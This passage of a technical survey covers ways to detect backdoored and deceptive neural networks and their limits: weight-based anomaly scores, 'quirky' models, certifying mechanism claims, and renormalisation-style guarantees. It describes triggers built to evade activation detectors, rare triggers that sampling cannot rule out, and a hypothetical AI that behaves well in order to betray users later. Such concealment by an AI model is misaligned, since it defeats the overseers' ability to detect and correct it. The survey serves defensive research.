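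Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, built a detector that doesn't look at activations. They generate many slightly altered copies of the network that stay close to the original and still do well on trusted examples. For each copy they measure the loss, which is high when the copy fits an answer badly. If a new input and a trusted example rely on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together from copy to copy. The score is the average correlation with the $n$ trusted examples $z_i$,

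$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i; w),\ \ell(x, \hat y; w)\big)$$

where $w$ stands for the altered weights, $\ell$ is the loss and $\hat y$ is the original network's own answer to $x$. A low score indicates an anomaly.

The table compares this score with the best of four detectors that use activations. Each figure is the probability that a random triggered input looks more anomalous than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance.

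| Backdoor in a language model | Best activation detector | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt (Gemma 2B) | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A fixed tag in the prompt (Llama 8B) | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| A biography that suggests the user is a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A trigger trained to leave activations looking normal | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The last row matters most because it shows that the weights can reveal a difference that the activations don't. The method did less well when the backdoor was faint. On image networks, when 5 per cent of the training images contained the trigger, it scored 0.93 on a scale where a useless defence scores 0.5. The next best method scored 0.83. When only 0.1 per cent of the images contained the trigger, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59. Keenan and colleagues also chose the threshold that gave the best score in each case, which someone who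 doesn't know the attack can't do.

Earlier results on a harder task were mixed. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when a prompt mentions a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a flawed rule when it mentions a name from another, such as Bob. The detectors learned from easy questions with names from Alice's group, then had to pick out the cases from Bob's group among hard questions with new names. One of the better detectors averaged 0.94 on Mistral 7B but 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B, and no detector worked across all models and tasks.

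Johnston and colleagues also scored the questions on which both rules give the same answer. The same detector reached 0.93 and 0.81 on them, so it could often distinguish two computations that behaved identically. But it may have relied partly on the names, since detection became harder on most datasets when the team replaced the two original names with a larger set.

### What counts as the normal reason

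All these detectors need examples on which the network's mechanism is normal as well as its output. If the four-state machine's trusted set includes triggered inputs whose false reports nobody noticed, the deception becomes part of the baseline for normal behaviour. Keenan and colleagues found that performance declined only gradually when up to 5 per cent of the trusted examples contained the trigger.

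It is also unclear where one mechanism ends and another begins. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that sparse autoencoders and similar tools identify active features but not active mechanisms. Suppose a thief uses a new kind of drill and the AI system defeats it with a new countermeasure. The diamond is still in the vault, but arguably not for the usual reason. A strict detector would raise a false alarm here, while a looser one might miss real tampering.

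Deception raises the same difficulty in reverse. A system that behaves well only to gain power later might betray its users for that same underlying reason. Christiano hoped that a detector could still distinguish the two cases. During training, the system's answers vary because its beliefs vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. During a betrayal, its answers vary because its strategy varies. The reasons for the two behaviors are therefore the same at a coarse level of description and different at a finer one. To build a detector, someone must decide which reasons count as the same, which again means choosing which distinctions to discard.

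The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that ARC treats it as an optional part of its plan that is mostly on hold. ARC now works mainly on explaining why trained models perform well at all. Christiano, who has returned to lead ARC, describes two bets in *Returning to ARC* (2026): that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon. He considers the first very likely and the second less likely than not, and gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete.

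*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) discusses a precise version of the first bet. Take a random reversible circuit that turns $3n$ bits into $3n$ bits. It has $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros, and each has a chance of about $2^{-n}$ of giving an output that also ends in $n$ zeros. We would therefore expect about $2^n$ inputs to do so, or roughly a thousand if $n = 10$. A circuit with no such inputs would be an extraordinary coincidence. The conjecture is that every circuit with no such inputs has an explanation that a fast program can check, and that this program accepts no explanation for at least 99 per cent of random circuits.

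The conjecture, if true, is evidence that rare behaviour leaves structure people can detect. Otherwise, circuits can have striking properties without any findable reason, and we should expect the same inside AI models. Dunbar and Aaronson identify a class of random neural networks that behave almost like random functions, on which researchers could study the conjecture, but they don't settle it.

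### How many experiments a claim requires

Some claims about a network's mechanism are precise enough to certify by experiment. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, work out which ones, and how many trials they need. The inputs are a claim, a list of possible experiments and a tolerated error probability $\alpha$. The central quantity is the information distance

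$$D^*(\theta) = \max_{w}\ \inf_{\theta'}\ \sum_a w_a\, \text{KL}\big(P^a_\theta \,\|\, P^a_{\theta'}\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the true mechanism, $\theta'$ ranges over all mechanisms for which the claim is false, and $w_a$ is the share of trials spent on experiment $a$. $P^a_\theta$ is the distribution of that experiment's outcomes under $\theta$. The divergence $\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum P \log (P/Q)$ is the average evidence per trial for $P$ over $Q$ when $P$ is true. $D^*$ is the average evidence per trial against the alternative that is hardest to rule out, using the best mix of experiments.

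If $D^*$ is positive, a procedure that is sure to establish the claim needs on average at least

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials, and the best procedures approach this bound as $\alpha$ gets smaller. Suppose a swap of activations succeeds 95 per cent of the time, and the claim is that it succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time. Then $D^*$ is about 0.0167, and an error probability of 5 per cent requires at least 180 trials. If the true rate is 91 per cent, the minimum is about 5,200.

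If $D^*$ is 0, the chance of asserting the claim never exceeds $\alpha$, however many trials one runs. This can happen when the experiments only observe behaviour. He and colleagues built a network of four noisy units that feed back into each other, and a chain of units without feedback that has exactly the same relation between input and output at a chosen delay. Integrated information, a measure from a theory of consciousness of how far a system works as a whole, is 0.28 bits for the first and 0 for the second. Each possible output has the same probability under both, so all the divergences are 0. Recording one internal unit distinguishes them, with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. The four-state machine's reports without the trigger are also the same for $g = 0$ and $g = 1$, but a single trial with the trigger shows which value is correct if one knows whether the door is locked.

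### Perfect accuracy with different circuits

He and colleagues then trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time, to track whether a sequence of bits contains an odd number of ones. All 30 reached 100 per cent accuracy, so a summary based on accuracy would put them all into one cell. Each network had six hidden units, so the team could try interchange interventions on every set of them. They defined the circuit size as the smallest number of units whose swapped activations carry the answer over in more than 90 per cent of cases. The circuit had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

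Because the definition depends on a threshold, the circuit size can also jump when very little has changed. In one network it fell from four to three between two training checkpoints, while accuracy was 100 per cent at both.

Before testing each claim about language models, the team wrote it down along with the number of interventions they expected to need. The claims had the form "at most $k$ attention heads are enough", and covered seven models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters on three tasks. Of 223 claims, 220 were certified, each after between 32 and about 45,000 interventions. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range 89 per cent of the time. Showing that no smaller set is enough takes far more interventions, because every smaller set has to be ruled out. Excluding all pairs of heads took 100,000 to 300,000. Recalling a country's capital took exactly two heads in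 a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but exactly three in closely related models with 0.5 and 3 billion.

Certificates are safer than the usual practice of estimating success on a batch of prompts. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, estimates from 100 prompts still led to its acceptance 38 per cent of the time. But a certificate only covers the claim as stated. As parasite features show, a successful swap doesn't prove that the network normally uses what was swapped, though swapping whole heads is less prone to this problem than swapping a learned direction. A success rate above 90 per cent also leaves up to a tenth of the prompts unexplained.

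### Comparing networks without explaining either

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* asks whether two networks use the same algorithm, without first finding out what it is. Its principle is that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The test, called Congruity, approximates this as follows:

1. Change parts of the first network that don't affect its behaviour on the task. This gives a variant that should still use the same algorithm.
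2. Measure whether the variant's activations are closer to those of the first network or to those of the second, allowing for linear changes of coordinates.
3. Repeat with many variants of both networks. If each variant is as often closer to the other network as to its own, the score is near 1. If it is always closer to its own, the score is 0.

To check the test, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. They built 100 transformers for each algorithm, all at least 96 per cent accurate. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting and a counting network averaged 0.01. On the sentences about Mary and John, pairs from the same model family averaged 0.73 in one family and 0.92 in the other. Pairs of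 a GPT-2 and a Pythia model averaged 0.13, and earlier research had found that these two families use different circuits.

The guarantee relates the difference between algorithms to the difference between activations, and it weakens as the interpretations become coarser. An interpretation that records only the output has so many implementations that the bound excludes very little. The first step can also miss rare behaviour. A component that responds only to a trigger has no effect on ordinary inputs, so someone who tests only on those inputs would treat it as free to change. The test could then count a network with a hidden trigger as equivalent to one without it.

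### Relevant and irrelevant directions

Physicists use a general method called renormalisation to decide which details still matter at large scales. They repeatedly replace groups of small parts with summaries, rescale the result to make it comparable with the previous stage, and track how each property changes. Properties that grow are called relevant, those that shrink are called irrelevant, and those that stay about the same are called marginal.

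Adding up random numbers is a simple case. We start with about a million ($2^{20}$) independent numbers from the same distribution, replace each pair with its sum divided by $\sqrt 2$, and repeat until one number is left.

| Property of the distribution | Change in each round | After 20 rounds | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | multiplied by $\sqrt 2$ | 1,024 times as large | relevant |
| Variance | none | the same | marginal |
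| Skewness (lopsidedness) | divided by $\sqrt 2$ | 1/1,024 as large | irrelevant |
| Excess kurtosis (weight of the tails) | divided by 2 | about a millionth as large | irrelevant |

This is why sums of random numbers from very different distributions tend towards the same bell curve, which depends only on the average and the variance. Physicists call this universality.

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose to treat neural networks in the same way. The user would choose a notion of scale, a cutoff, one or more behaviours to preserve and a tolerance for error. The method would return a smaller set of features ordered by relevance, and a bound on the influence of everything discarded. If $c$ stands for the kept features, $d$ for the discarded details and $X$ for the behaviour of interest, the bound they hope for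 is

$$|X(c, d) - X(c, d')| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } d \text{ and } d'$$

They call this property separation of scales. It is Woodward's conditional irrelevance with some tolerance for error, and it would justify discarding $d$ even if an adversary could choose it.

Such a property has been proved for some physical systems, and experiments support it for others. Greenspan and colleagues do not prove it for any neural network, but they point to behaviour that resembles renormalisation, such as feature splitting in sparse autoencoders. They plan a toy model and a general tool as future work. Scale usually means distance or energy in a physical system, but its meaning in a network is unsettled. It might be the length of a passage of text, the size of an eigenvalue or some combination that nobody has identified.

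### When an irrelevant detail decides a rare case

A detail can be irrelevant in this sense and still determine what happens in a rare, severe case. Suppose each of the million numbers is normally +1 or −1, but is −1,000,000 with probability $10^{-14}$. This possibility adds only 1 per cent to the variance, but about one sum in 100 million contains such a number, which puts it about a thousand standard deviations from the average. An irrelevant property shrinks at each step, but it may still be large at the end if it started very large. Excess kurtosis is irrelevant, but here it starts at about 10 billion, so after 20 halvings it is still over 9,000.

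Greenspan and colleagues list a further danger, known in physics as dangerously irrelevant features, which shrink under coarse-graining but still have a decisive effect. The standard example is a magnet whose energy depends on its magnetisation $m$ as

$$E(m) = -m^2 + u\,m^4$$

The energy is lowest at $m^2 = 1/(2u)$. In more than four dimensions $u$ is irrelevant and shrinks towards 0, but dropping it removes the minimum and makes the predicted magnetisation infinite. Greenspan and colleagues also expect the attainable guarantee for networks to be probabilistic. Such a guarantee can hold on nearly all inputs and fail on the few that matter most.

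Training may make this worse. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism has to avoid harming ordinary performance, since tests would otherwise expose it. It must therefore depend mostly on flat directions, meaning changes to the weights that barely affect the loss on normal inputs. Someone who ranks directions by their effect on ordinary behaviour will discard these first. Their own detector does the opposite. It weights a direction with curvature $\lambda$ by

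$$\frac{1}{\beta\lambda + \gamma}$$

where $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are settings of the method. If both are 1, a flat direction has weight 1 and a direction with curvature 99 has weight 0.01. In real networks the separation is only partial, and the main evidence that hidden mechanisms lie in flat directions comes from a toy model.

Random sampling can't rule out such cases either, as $D^*$ shows. Suppose we know which doors are locked and want to certify that the four-state machine has $g = 0$. If the trigger appears with probability $p$, a machine with $g = 1$ gives a true report with probability $1 - p$, so each true report provides only $-\log(1-p)$, or roughly $p$, of evidence. If the trigger appears in one of every 10,000 inputs on average, we need about 30,000 true reports to reduce the probability of error to 5 per cent. If the trigger can be arbitrarily rare, $D^*$ is 0 and no number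 of reports is enough.

The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from the network's weights, without waiting for one to happen. Its rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. For example, if 520 of 1,000 numbers sampled from those up to $2^{30}$ have an even number of prime factors, a pollster would estimate that 52 per cent of all numbers in that range do. An estimator that follows the rule starts from 50 per cent, because nothing about the problem favours either answer, and corrects only for the 1,000 numbers it has checked, which barely changes the estimate. A larger change would require a reason why even counts should also be more common among the unchecked numbers.

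The centre has an algorithm of this kind for the average output of simple networks. It is more efficient than sampling, but the result is an average over networks with random weights. Training adds structure that such an estimate must account for, and someone could in principle scramble a network's weights so thoroughly that nobody could recover this structure. The centre therefore plans to record structure as it forms during training, but it doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this step.
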